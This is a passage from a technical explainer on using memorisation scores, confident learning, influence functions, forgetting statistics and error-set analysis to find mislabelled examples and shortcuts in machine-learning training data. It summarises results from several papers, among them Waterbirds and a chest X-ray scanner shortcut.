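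About 32% of the ImageNet training pictures scored 0.3 or more. The high-scoring pictures that Feldman and Zhang looked at were a mixture of unusual, highly ambiguous and mislabeled examples. Somebody therefore has to look at a high-scoring picture and check its label, just as they would for a training-set error.

Memorised examples can also be useful. Removing that 32% of ImageNet lowered accuracy on new pictures by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number at random lowered it by 2.6. On CIFAR-100, Feldman and Zhang found 1,015 pairs in which a memorised training picture made models much more likely to get a particular test picture right. The two pictures in most pairs looked alike, though the strongest effects almost always came from near-duplicates or photographs taken on the same occasion. Leaving out the training pictures in all these pairs reduced accuracy on the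 paired test pictures from 72% to 45%, but overall accuracy only from 76.1% to 73.5%.

They take this as support for a theory Feldman had proposed earlier. Many real datasets contain large numbers of rare subgroups, some with only one example in the training set. An algorithm can't tell whether a lone example is rare but useful or mislabelled, so it has to fit both kinds to do well on the rare subgroups. The contrast between memorising and learning is therefore too simple, since a memorised example of a white husky may be of no use for anything else or may be all the model has learned about white huskies.

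Feldman and Zhang also tried a method that was 720 times faster. They trained a network once on all the data, then retrained only its last layer on the random subsets. This found just 38 pictures with scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 for full retraining, because the earlier layers had already trained on the left-out pictures. Out-of-fold predictions from a pretrained network can have the same problem if the network's original training data included the left-out examples.

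### Using out-of-fold predictions to find wrong labels

*Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) uses out-of-fold predictions to estimate how many labels are wrong and which ones. Flagging every example whose label differs from the prediction works less well when the model is consistently more confident about some labels than others. Confident learning therefore sets a separate threshold for each label, equal to the average probability the model gives that label on examples that carry it.

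Suppose these thresholds are 0.9 for "wolf" and 0.7 for "dog". If the model gives a picture labeled "wolf" a 0.75 probability of being a dog, the picture passes the "dog" threshold, and the method counts it as a probable dog with a wrong label. A picture labeled "dog" with a 0.75 probability of being a wolf isn't counted, because 0.75 is below the "wolf" threshold. If an example passes several thresholds, the method chooses the label with the highest probability. It then arranges the counts in a table of given labels against probable true labels and scales them to the size of each class to estimate the number of wrong labels. The developer inspects or removes that many of the most suspicious examples.

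Northcutt and colleagues tested this method on CIFAR-10 after changing 20% of the labels. The basic version found 86–88% of the wrong labels, and 67–70% of its flags were correct. On the original ImageNet training set, where the correct labels were unknown, they checked a random 500 of the flagged pictures by hand and found a real problem with 58%. Some of the problems were in the list of labels. ImageNet has two separate classes called "maillot", and the method counted 645 pictures labeled "projectile" as probable missiles. Studying the model would not explain out-of-fold errors like these.

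*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, the source of the 3.3% estimate, also used confident learning. Five people looked at each flagged example they checked, and a flag counted as confirmed if fewer than three of them agreed with the given label. On average they confirmed 51% of flags, but the rate varied widely:

| Dataset | Flags checked | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|
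| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 100 | 15% |
| CIFAR-10 | 275 | 20% |
| ImageNet | 5,440 | 54% |
| AudioSet (sound clips) | 307 | 90% |

One false alarm was a correctly labelled aeroplane photographed from inside the cockpit. Unusual pictures like this can easily make up most of the flagged examples in a dataset with few wrong labels. They may also be the most interesting to somebody studying the model, because they show where its rule stops working.

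Confident learning can also miss many errors. It assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class, and every copy of the model learns from the same annotators. If the annotators label all huskies as wolves, the copies will agree with them. Larson and Leach found systematic mistakes like this in the scanned documents. Confident learning estimated that 2.0–6.0% of the labels were wrong, but their review found 11.8%. The best published model agrees with 98.8% of the given test labels, so it must be reproducing most of the wrong ones. Finding these mistakes requires a person with clear definitions of the categories, and the original dataset had none.

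Other recent tests give mixed results. Across 11 sets of noisy labels, Li and colleagues found that confident learning recovered 93% of the true error rate on average, and that 85% of its flags were correct. *Adaptive Label Error Detection* (2026) reports that confident learning caught only 42.3% of the wrong labels in a set of chest X-rays. The main reason was its cutoff for flagging labels, since it often ranked suspicious examples about as well as a rival method did. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) found that methods for finding label errors in object detection, where models mark objects in a picture, performed much worse on real mistakes than earlier tests on artificial ones had suggested. The CIFAR-10 figures above are therefore probably optimistic for real data.

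Leaving examples out of training may not be necessary if the only aim is to find wrong labels. Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025), in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, compared many methods and got the most consistent results by averaging a model's predictions for its own training examples over all the passes of training. That average includes predictions from before the model memorised the labels. This method requires recording the predictions during training.

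### Influence functions

Out-of-fold predictions show that the rest of the training set leads to a wrong answer, but they don't identify the examples responsible. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a technique from statistics that estimates, without retraining, how removing one training example z would change the loss on another example z′:

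change in loss on z′ ≈ (1/n) ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

Here n is the number of training examples. The gradient ∇L(z) lists how fast the loss on z changes as each parameter changes. The Hessian H is a matrix of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average training loss curves in each direction. Two examples have a strong influence on each other when their gradients line up in a direction where the rest of the training set only weakly constrains the parameters. The result is positive if z was helping the model on z′, meaning that removing z would raise the loss on z′, and negative if z was doing harm.

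The approximation treats removal as a very small change, which works for a 1 km trip in the taxi example but not for the 9 km trip. It predicts that removing a 1 km trip would change the price per kilometre from £3 to £3.011, which is correct to the nearest tenth of a penny. For the 9 km trip it predicts £2.90, but the true answer is £2. The predicted change is too small because the Hessian still includes the long trip, which supplies 81 of the 90 units of curvature. In linear regression, the estimated change in the parameters is always the true change multiplied by 1 − h, where h is the example's leverage, so the estimate is worst for the examples with the most leverage.

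Koh and Liang compared the estimates with the results of retraining. The two matched closely for a simple classifier of handwritten digits. For a small neural network with 2,616 parameters, whose training had not fully converged, the correlation was 0.86 across the 100 most influential examples.

Koh and Liang's clearest example of tracing an error uses a model that predicts whether diabetic patients will be readmitted to hospital. The training set described 20,000 patients by 127 features. It included 24 children under ten, of whom 3 had been readmitted. Koh and Liang removed 20 of the other 21, leaving 4 children, 3 of whom had been readmitted. The model trained on the remaining data misclassified many children in the test set.

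The model's parameters did not reveal why, since 14 features had larger coefficients than the one marking a patient as a child. Koh and Liang then picked a misclassified child at random and computed the influence of every training patient on the prediction. The four children were each 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient. The three who had been readmitted pushed the prediction towards the error, and the fourth pushed it away. The same four would probably be the most influential for other misclassified children, so influence scores can also group errors with a common source.

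Influence scores can also help explain correct predictions. Koh and Liang trained two models to tell dogs from fish and chose a test picture of a fish that both classified correctly. For one model, the influential training pictures were those with pixels similar to the test picture's. The other had learned to recognize the distinctive look of clownfish, and some of its most helpful training pictures were of dogs. The two models gave the same answer for different reasons, and a list of their errors would not have included this picture.

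But influence estimates are weakest when the model fits every label. Li and colleagues show that an example's gradient is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the label. As training drives p towards 1, the gradient shrinks towards zero, and the estimated influence shrinks with it. Koh and Liang had used an example's influence on itself to find wrong labels in a spam filter's training set, but this measure works poorly when the model fits every label. On the noisiest human labels, it scored at most 0.76 at separating wrong labels from right ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

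Li and colleagues avoid this problem by ignoring the size of the gradient and using only its pattern across the parameters. If a picture of a cat is labelled "dog", its pattern doesn't match that of other pictures labelled "dog", even after the model has fitted the label. The pattern fits better when they recompute it with the label "cat". On the same data, this test scored 0.94–0.96. It needs only the finished model and takes 14 seconds for 5,000 pictures, compared with about 23 minutes for confident learning. It misses more of the wrong labels, especially when the correct class is similar to the labelled one, but 94% of the labels it flags are wrong.

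### Tracing the outputs of language models

The formula assumes that training has reached the minimum of the loss and that the loss curves upwards in every direction around it. *Under the Influence* (2026) points out that developers rarely train neural models that far, and that the loss is often flat or curves downwards in some directions. The Hessian is also far too large to compute exactly for a language model.

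*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) reviews the later methods. Some approximate the Hessian or compress the gradients, some track the model through training, and others retrain it on random subsets of the data, as Feldman and Zhang did. TracIn, a widely used method, drops the Hessian and compares gradients at checkpoints saved during training. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) starts from a text the model generated. Its method adjusts one copy of the model to make that text more likely and another to make it less likely, then ranks training examples by how much their loss differs between the two copies.

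These rankings are hard to check. The most direct test is to remove an example and train again, but the randomness of training can easily hide the effect of one example. *LoRIF* (2026) ran such a test with a training set of only 1,024 text passages. Removing 50 of them one at a time, and repeating everything from 50 random starts, took 2,550 training runs.

Since this takes too much computation for large models, researchers often use substitutes, as *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution* (2026) explains. One is fact tracing, which tests whether a method ranks the training documents that state a fact above the rest. Fact tracing does not test whether a document caused an output. If ten documents state the same fact, removing any one of them may not change the output.

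*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several recent studies of large language models in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to what happened when researchers removed training examples or changed their weights. For a language model, a high influence score is therefore a good reason to read a training example, but weak evidence that the example caused the error. To test whether the top-ranked examples caused it, a developer can remove them as a group, retrain the model, and compare the result with retraining after removing the same number of examples at random.

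## What does the order in which examples are learned show?

A network that finishes training with no errors on its training set made many errors earlier in training. A developer can record them by running the model on the whole training set after every pass and saving the probability it gives to each label. Pickler and colleagues averaged records like these to find wrong labels. Other researchers have used such records to study which rules a network learns first and which examples those rules get wrong.

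### Forgetting events, confidence and variability

*An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning* (Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues, 2018) defines a forgetting event as one in which a network goes from right to wrong on a training example. Checking every example after every update would take too much computation, so the researchers check each one only when it comes up in training, about once per pass, and miss some forgetting events. An example is "unforgettable" if the network learns it and never gets it wrong again.

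*Dataset Cartography* (2020) uses the probability that the model gives to an example's label. Its two measures are confidence, which is the mean of that probability over all passes, and variability, which is the standard deviation. Here are both for three made-up pictures over six passes:

| Picture (label) | Probability of the label after passes 1–6 | Confidence | Variability | Forgetting events |
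|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf in snow ("wolf") | 0.70, 0.85, 0.95, 0.95, 0.97, 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 |
| White husky ("dog") | 0.20, 0.60, 0.40, 0.70, 0.30, 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 2 |
| Husky on grass, mislabelled ("wolf") | 0.10, 0.10, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0 |

The white husky's probabilities add up to 3.0, so its confidence is 3.0 / 6 = 0.50. The probabilities differ from 0.50 by 0.3, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3. The squares of these differences average 0.047, and the square root of that is 0.22. With two labels, the model is right when the probability is above 0.5, so it forgets the husky after pass 2 and again after pass 4. After pass 6 the model matches all three labels, so the error set is empty.

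A data map plots every example by these two measures. *Dataset Cartography* calls examples with high confidence and low variability easy to learn, those with low confidence and low variability hard to learn, and those with high variability ambiguous. "Ambiguous" describes the model's behaviour, and a person may find the same example clear. In experiments on four language datasets, the ambiguous examples contributed most to accuracy on data from other distributions, and the hard-to-learn examples were often mislabelled.

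Toneva and colleagues counted forgetting events in MNIST, in a copy of MNIST with every digit's pixels scrambled in the same way, and in CIFAR-10. The share of training pictures that were unforgettable in all five training runs was 91.7% in MNIST, 75.3% in the scrambled copy and 31.3% in CIFAR-10. The unforgettable pictures in CIFAR-10 were obvious ones, such as an aeroplane in a clear sky, while the most forgotten had unusual features. Removing the least-forgotten 30% of CIFAR-10 before training barely changed accuracy on new pictures, whereas removing pictures at random lowered it quickly.

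They also trained a network alternately on 5,000 unforgettable pictures and 5,000 that earlier runs had forgotten at least once. The network stayed accurate on the unforgettable pictures while it trained only on the forgotten ones, but it lost much more of its accuracy on the forgotten pictures while it trained only on the unforgettable ones. A rule that fits the harder, forgotten pictures apparently also covers most of the easy ones, but not the other way around.

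### Simple rules first

This pattern would make sense if networks first learned a simple rule that works on most examples and later added to it. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues tested this idea in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (2019), using tasks with two labels, such as telling animals from objects in CIFAR-10. Their simple rule was a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel value by a fixed weight, adds the results and assigns a label based on whether the total is above a threshold.

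A network and a linear classifier can have the same accuracy and be right about different pictures, so comparing accuracies isn't enough. Let F be the network's answer, L the linear classifier's answer and Y the label. The mutual information I(F;Y) measures how much F reveals about Y, and I(F;Y | L) measures how much it still reveals to someone who already knows L. The part of the network's performance that the linear classifier explains is

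μ = I(F;Y) − I(F;Y | L).

If the network gave the same answers as the linear classifier, the second term would be zero and μ would equal I(F;Y). Nakkiran and colleagues calculated μ when the network had become as good as the linear classifier. On a task that separates the first five CIFAR-10 classes from the last five, the linear classifier explained 80% of the network's performance. A random classifier equally informative about the labels would have explained 31%.

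As training continued, I(F;Y) rose but μ stayed about level, even when the network eventually fit every training label. The network therefore kept what it had in common with the linear classifier and added to it. Nakkiran and colleagues conjecture that later stages work in the same way, with each adding something more complex. *SGD learning on neural networks* (2023) gives this some theoretical support. It proves a version of a conjecture that networks learn a function in successive steps, for two-layer networks, random inputs and a particular class of target functions.

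In *Let's Agree to Agree*, Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2019) asked whether different networks learn examples in the same order. They trained 27 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, on ImageNet from different random starts. After each pass through the training data, they calculated the share of copies that classified each picture correctly. Nearly all copies were right about some pictures and nearly all were wrong about the rest, and pictures moved from the second group to the first as training went on. If the copies had learned independently, some would have been right about a typical picture and others wrong.

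Networks with different architectures learned the pictures in a similar order. Averaging, over all passes, the share of networks that classify a picture correctly gives a score for how early networks learn it. These scores correlated at 0.97 between ResNet-50 and DenseNet, and at 0.87 between ResNet-50 and AlexNet, an older network with nearly twice the error rate. ResNet-50 first learned the pictures that AlexNet could learn, then learned others.

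If both findings hold for the wolf and dog pictures, a network large enough to memorise all 1,000 labels would probably still learn the snow rule first. After a few passes, it would correctly classify most of the 950 pictures that fit the rule and misclassify most of the 50 exceptions. The developer could then find a pattern in the early errors that is missing from the final error set. More generally, the examples that a network still gets wrong early in training should be the exceptions to the simplest rule that works for most of the data. Some methods for finding minority groups in a dataset rely on this.

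The first of three difficulties with the inference is that nobody can say in advance which rule is simplest for a given network. Nakkiran and colleagues deliberately don't propose a general measure of complexity, and Hacohen and colleagues leave open why some examples are easier than others. A developer who finds 50 early errors still has to work out what they have in common.

A shared order depends on both the data and the learning method. When Hacohen and colleagues gave pictures random labels, different networks learned them in different orders. The same happened with some artificial datasets that had correct labels. AdaBoost, a method that combines many simple classifiers, learned CIFAR-10 in an order that correlated only 0.35 with the networks' order. Hacohen and colleagues also found that the same example could be easy in one dataset and hard in another.

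Errors made early in training are evidence about the rule the network was following then, and the finished network may follow a different one. The finding that networks retain the linear classifier they learn early makes it more plausible that the finished network still uses snow, but it concerns performance across a whole dataset. To find out, the developer has to test the finished network on new pictures of dogs in snow.

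### Does a difficulty score belong to the example or to the run?

How often a model forgets an example, how confident it is in the correct answer and how long it takes to learn the example are all measures of difficulty. If these scores changed completely when a developer trained the same network again, they would reflect little more than chance events in one run.

The early studies found considerable agreement between runs. Toneva and colleagues repeated their CIFAR-10 training with ten random seeds, which determine the starting parameters and the order of the examples. Forgetting counts from two runs correlated at 0.89 on average. *Dataset Cartography* reports correlations of at least 0.75 between seeds. Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, found a lower correlation, 0.52, for the pass through the data after which the network always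 gets an example right.

Daga and Ramu (2026), in *Not All Forgetting Is Equal*, provide the most detailed test. They studied fine-tuning, in which a network already trained on one task, here ImageNet, is trained on another. Their two datasets were 2,064 retinal scans, which doctors had sorted into seven categories, and 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. They used ResNet-18, a convolutional network that builds up its answer from small patches of the picture, and DeiT-Small, a transformer that can relate distant parts of the picture from its first layer. They trained only the last layer for five passes through the data, then the whole network for up to 45 more.

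They recorded whether the network was right about every training picture after each pass, and fitted a curve to each picture's record from the pass at which the network first got it right. The curve assumes that the probability of still being right after t passes is e^(−λt), so a larger λ means faster forgetting. They repeated this with ten seeds, always using the same training pictures, and compared the rankings by λ:

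| Rank correlation of λ | Retinal scans | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| Two runs of ResNet-18 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| Two runs of DeiT-Small | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| One run of each | 0.30 | 0.19 |

Some pictures are therefore harder than others regardless of the seed, but a single run ranks them only roughly, and rankings agree even less between architectures. ResNet-18 usually trained for more passes, which gave it more opportunities to forget, but when Daga and Ramu cut every run to the same number of passes, agreement was still clearly lower between the architectures than within either of them. On the birds, the two networks also processed different numbers of pictures per update, which may explain part of the difference. The 10% of pictures with the highest λ overlapped between the architectures 5.6 times as much as they would by chance for the retinal scans, and 2.7 times as much for the birds.

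The curve described forgetting poorly. Only 0.1–0.8% of pictures followed the pattern it assumes, in which the network learns a picture, forgets it and never relearns it. More than half were never forgotten, and nearly all the others alternated between learned and forgotten. Among pictures with at least one forgetting event, the network had a 2–5% chance per pass of forgetting one it had right and a 47–70% chance of relearning one it had wrong. Daga and Ramu conclude that λ mainly separates pictures that the network forgets at some point from those it never forgets, and that counting forgetting events would do this more directly. The counts correlated at 0.37–0.56 between runs of the same architecture.

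An earlier version of the study reported that forgetting was not reproducible at all. In that version, changing the seed also changed which pictures were in the training set. The study matched pictures by their position in the list, so it mostly compared different pictures and found correlations between 0.002 and 0.137. Matching pictures from the same runs by file name raised the correlations to 0.35–0.53. Anyone comparing two runs can make this mistake, and the software will not report an error.

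Differences in training may explain why these correlations are lower than the 0.89 that Toneva and colleagues found. Toneva and colleagues trained from scratch for 200 passes on 50,000 pictures, while Daga and Ramu fine-tuned for 17 to 50 passes on about 1,400 or 5,100. More passes produce more events to count, which makes the count less dependent on luck. The two studies also used different kinds of correlation.

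Averaging over several runs helps for the same reason. If single runs have a correlation of r, and the differences between them are random, then averages over k runs should have a correlation of about

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

With r = 0.89 and k = 5, the formula gives 0.98, the correlation Toneva and colleagues measured between two groups of five runs. Hacohen and colleagues report a correlation of 0.99 between two groups of 13 ResNet-50 networks, which by the same formula implies about 0.88 between single networks. Daga and Ramu found a correlation of 0.45 for ResNet-18 on retinal scans, so a developer would need to average about five runs to reach 0.80.

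Daga and Ramu also tried to use the scores to improve training, by showing the network some pictures more often than others. They tried easy pictures first, hard pictures first, and a schedule that favoured pictures the network was likely to have forgotten. In the strongest version, the most favoured picture was 28 times as likely to come up as the least favoured. None of 48 comparisons with uniform sampling showed a significant difference after correcting for the number of comparisons. With only three runs per method, however, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about four percentage points or more. The high rate of relearning may explain the result, because a network that usually relearns a forgotten picture within a pass or two would gain little from seeing it more often. The result is evidence against using difficulty scores to decide how often to show each picture,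 but it has little bearing on whether the scores help to explain what a model has learned.

### Rare, ambiguous or mislabelled

A reproducible score doesn't show why an example is hard. As with a high memorisation score, the example may be rare, unclear or mislabelled. Rare examples aren't always hard. The rarest category of retinal scan had only 19 training images, and ResNet-18 never forgot 87.5% of them, although Daga and Ramu showed the network scans from small categories more often. Among the birds, the most forgotten included the California gull, which closely resembles other species in the set, while the least forgotten included the blue jay, which is easy to tell apart.

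Forgetting counts are an unreliable way to find wrong labels. Toneva and colleagues changed 20% of the labels in CIFAR-10 at random and found that the most forgotten pictures were ones with changed labels. Maini and colleagues changed 10% and found that forgetting counts hardly separated wrong labels from right ones. They suggest that networks often learn mislabelled examples too late to have much time to forget them, as with the husky on grass in the first table. Both findings may be right, since Toneva and colleagues trained for at least twice as many passes, which left more time for forgetting.

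Maini and colleagues propose a different measure, second-split forgetting. They divide the training set at random into halves A and B, train a network on A until it gets everything right, and then continue training on B alone. An example in A is scored by the number of passes over B after which the network always gets it wrong.

Suppose A contains a husky on grass labelled "wolf" and the only picture of a dog in a Halloween costume. B contains many correctly labelled dogs on grass, and training on them pushes the network's answer for the husky back to "dog", so it soon forgets the wrong label. Nothing in B resembles the dog in costume, so the network's answer for that picture changes slowly. In the experiments, networks forgot mislabelled examples quickly and rare ones slowly. They mostly didn't forget complex examples, which needed a more complicated rule but had plenty of others like them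 in B.

The table below gives their results for finding the changed labels, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Imagenette is a small, easy part of ImageNet.

| Measure | Imagenette | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of forgetting events | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.30 |
| Pass at which the network learns the example for good | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Mean confidence during training | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
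| Second-split forgetting | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Second-split forgetting combined with learning time | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.93 |

Maini and colleagues write that second-split forgetting does better than the alternatives on every dataset, but mean confidence does slightly better on CIFAR-10. The combination is the best of these methods on all three datasets. Second-split forgetting scores were fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.81 between seeds and 0.63 between architectures. The method needs a suitable learning rate in the second stage, because with very small updates the network can learn B without forgetting anything in A.

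The area under the margin, a method that Geoff Pleiss and colleagues introduced in 2020, needs only one training run. A network produces a raw score for each label before it calculates probabilities. The margin is the raw score of the given label minus the highest raw score among the others, and the area under the margin is the average margin over the passes. With two labels, the margin is ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the given label. For the three pictures in the first table, the averages are 2.6 for the wolf in snow, 0 for the white husky and −1.6 for the mislabelled husky. The idea is that training on correctly labelled examples of the same kind keeps raising a mislabelled example's score for its true label, so its margin stays negative for much of training. Few other examples lower a rare example's margin in this way, so it should rise sooner.

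Both methods depend on which examples the network treats as similar. If it relies on snow, correctly labelled wolves in snow will push a dog in snow towards "wolf", just as dogs on grass push the mislabelled husky towards "dog", and the dog's correct label will look wrong. Maini and colleagues found a real case when they trained a network to tell horses from aeroplanes. The first pictures it forgot included horses against the sky and aeroplanes on green backgrounds. These pictures were correctly labelled, and forgetting them showed that the network was using the background. A developer who automatically deleted the most suspicious examples would have deleted this evidence of the shortcut.

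### A scanner shortcut in chest X-rays

Sourget, Claßen and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models*, used data maps to find a possible shortcut in classifying chest X-rays. They trained networks to detect pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in images from a Spanish hospital that used two scanners. The scanners contributed almost equal numbers of training images, but 270 of the 306 cases of pneumothorax came from the Philips scanner and only 36 from the Imaging Dynamics scanner. A network could therefore reduce its loss by treating images from the Imaging Dynamics scanner as less likely to show pneumothorax.

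Sourget and colleagues drew the maps for test images, which the networks had not trained on, so memorisation could not hide a shortcut. Three positive cases stood out because the networks gave them a much lower probability of pneumothorax throughout training. All three came from the Imaging Dynamics scanner. When Sourget and colleagues trained networks only on Philips images, these three no longer stood out, even though the networks had never seen an image from that scanner. All three patients were also men, but training only on men did not change the pattern, so sex is an unlikely explanation.

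Those three cases were the only positive test cases from that scanner, which is very few, but the thousands of test images without pneumothorax also separated clearly by scanner. The networks' accuracy fits the same explanation. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, networks trained on all the images scored 0.80 on the whole test set, but only 0.64 on Philips images and 0.53 on Imaging Dynamics images. Since 74 of the 77 positive test cases came from the Philips scanner, a rule based only on the scanner would score about 0.73 on the whole test set and exactly 0.5 on each scanner separately.

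The developers noticed the three images on the data map, but they needed the hospital's records of which scanner had produced each image to suspect a cause. The comparison with networks trained only on Philips images then gave much stronger evidence than the map alone, because the pattern changed when the suspected cause did.

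## Can training-set errors expose a shortcut?

The scanner in the chest X-rays is an example of a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the task is about. Shortcuts rarely work on every example. A model that relies on one will tend to be wrong where the shortcut and the label disagree, so these exceptions should make up a much larger share of its errors than of its training set. In the extreme case of the snow model, wolves without snow and dogs in snow make up 5% of the training set and 100% of the errors, an enrichment of 20.

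A real network may learn the shortcut, the intended feature or some of both. In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) trained networks on handwritten digits in which 99% of the pictures had a colour that matched the digit. A network trained to name the digit was right about only 50% of new pictures in which colour and digit were unrelated, compared with 96% for a network whose training data didn't have the association. The association did no harm when the task was to name the colour, and accuracy was 99.97%. Nam and colleagues conclude that a shortcut causes trouble only if it is easier to learn than the task. When the task was to name the digit, the loss on training pictures whose colour didn't match rose at first, and fell only once the loss on the other pictures was close to zero.

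Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, prove something similar for a simplified model of a neural network. Let α be the share of training examples on which the shortcut agrees with the label, βₛ the strength of the shortcut and β꜀ the strength of the real feature. Their condition is

βₛ(2α − 1) > β꜀.

For the wolves and dogs, α is 0.95, so snow would have to be more than 1.11 times as strong a feature as the animal. If the condition holds, then for a period at the start of training, the loss calculated from the model's average output over random starting parameters is above ln 2 on every exception and below ln 2 on every other example. A loss of ln 2 corresponds to a probability of 0.5, so the model misclassifies exactly the exceptions during this period.

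### The error sets in Just Train Twice

In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) measured how closely real error sets match this picture. Their method for improving models starts by training an ordinary model for a limited number of passes through the data and listing the training examples it gets wrong. They then train a new model on data that repeats each of those examples many times, for instance 100. The first model's training has to stop early because the model might otherwise fit every label, leaving no errors to list.

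They used four datasets with known shortcuts:

- Waterbirds consists of birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto backgrounds. The labels are "waterbird" and "landbird", and about 95% of each have the matching background, water or land.
- CelebA consists of photographs of celebrities, labelled "blond" or "not blond". Very few of the men are blond.
- MultiNLI consists of pairs of sentences. The second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). Words such as "no" and "never" are common in contradictions.
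- CivilComments consists of online comments labelled "toxic" or "non-toxic", in which toxicity is associated with mentions of certain demographic groups.

Liu and colleagues knew which training examples had the shortcut feature. They kept this information out of training and used it afterwards to examine the error sets. The table gives their results for each dataset's worst group, the combination of label and feature on which an ordinary model has the lowest test accuracy.

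| Dataset | Worst group | Share of training set | Share of error set | Enrichment | Share of the group in the error set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbirds on land | 1.2% | 19.1% | 15.9 | 87.5% |
| CelebA | Blond men | 0.9% | 9.4% | 10.4 | 94.7% |
| MultiNLI | Neutral pairs with a negation | 1.0% | 2.2% | 2.2 | 67.1% |
| CivilComments | Toxic comments that mention Christians | 0.9% | 7.8% | 8.6 | 96.9% |

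On Waterbirds the enrichment is large, and the error set includes nearly all of the worst group. Yet about four fifths of the errors are something else. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, lists the size of each Waterbirds group, which makes it possible to estimate what the rest are:

| Pictures | Number in training set | Enrichment | Errors (estimate) | Error rate (estimate) |
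|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 15.92 | 49 | 88% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 6.97 | 68 | 37% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 2.40 | 136 | 13% |
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 0.02 | 4 | 0.1% |

More than half of the roughly 257 errors are waterbirds on water, where the background matches the bird. Liu and colleagues suspect that class imbalance causes these errors. Only 23% of the training pictures show waterbirds, so a partly trained model tends to predict "landbird". The background exceptions (waterbirds on land and landbirds on water) account for about 46% of the errors, and the stopped model classifies about half of all the exceptions correctly.

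Within each label, as with the wolves and dogs, these errors depend on the background. Landbirds have a much higher error rate on water than on land, while the reverse is true for waterbirds. A model that treats water as a sign of a waterbird would produce this pattern. A developer who split the errors only by background would miss it. They would see an error rate of about 16% on water and 1.5% on land, and could wrongly conclude that water simply makes birds harder to recognise.

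Matching by label also helps with MultiNLI, where a random sample of 100 errors would contain only about two members of the worst group. Among contradictions, the enrichment is 0.19 for pairs with a negation and 1.35 for pairs without. The other two labels show the reverse: the enrichment is 2.2 with a negation and 1.07 without for neutral pairs, and 1.14 with and 0.73 without for pairs where the second sentence follows from the first. The model evidently treats negation as a sign of contradiction, but a developer has to think of splitting the pairs by negation to see this.

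The high figures for CivilComments mostly reflect the rarity of toxic comments and have little to do with the shortcut. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) reports that 11.3% of the training comments are toxic. A model that called every comment non-toxic would therefore give every group of toxic comments an enrichment of 1 / 0.113 = 8.8. Liu and colleagues found values between 8.48 and 8.58 for toxic comments about each of the eight demographic groups, and below 0.1 for non-toxic comments about each group. The stopped model had apparently learned little more than that most comments are not toxic. Label rarity probably also explains why about three quarters of the errors in CelebA are pictures of blond women, since only 15% of the pictures are labelled "blond".

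### Do the individual errors matter?

Retraining on the enlarged error sets raised accuracy on the worst group by an average of 16 percentage points across the four datasets, and from 72.6% to 86.7% on Waterbirds. Liu and colleagues then changed the Waterbirds error set to find out which part of it was responsible. When they replaced every picture with a random one from the same group, which the first model may have classified correctly, accuracy on the worst group was still 86%. When they removed the waterbirds on water, it fell to 80.7%.

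So the proportions of the groups seem to matter, and the particular pictures hardly at all. In a further test in the paper's appendix, replacing only the pictures with matching backgrounds with others of the same kind lowered the worst group's accuracy considerably. This appears to contradict the other results, but the swap also changes the balance of labels. About 77% of the random replacements would be landbirds, compared with about 3% of the pictures they replace. All of these results concern retraining on a single dataset, but they give developers a reason to look for what many errors have in common before reading much into any one of them.

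The gain in accuracy is weak evidence that the error set has captured a shortcut. Idrissi and colleagues ignored the errors and showed the model each label equally often. This averaged 76.2% worst-group accuracy over the same four datasets, compared with 74.1% for Just Train Twice and 73.5% for ordinary training. In their tests on Waterbirds, carefully tuned ordinary training was about as good as Just Train Twice (85.5% and 85.6%). Balancing the labels would not expose a shortcut, but it corrects some of the same imbalance as giving the error set more weight.

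### When to stop training

Which examples end up in the error set depends on how long the first model trains. On Waterbirds, the final model did well on the worst group when the first model trained for 40 to 60 passes, and less well when it trained for much less or much more. The best setting was 60 passes for Waterbirds, one for CelebA and two for each of the language datasets. A developer with a new dataset has no obvious way to guess the best number of passes.

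Liu and colleagues chose their settings by trying several values and checking accuracy on the worst group in a validation set, which is held-out data for choosing settings. This required someone to record the background of each validation picture. When they used average accuracy instead, which needs no such records, the worst group's accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. A small number of records can be enough, since the worst group's accuracy on Waterbirds was still 86.9% with only 119 validation pictures.

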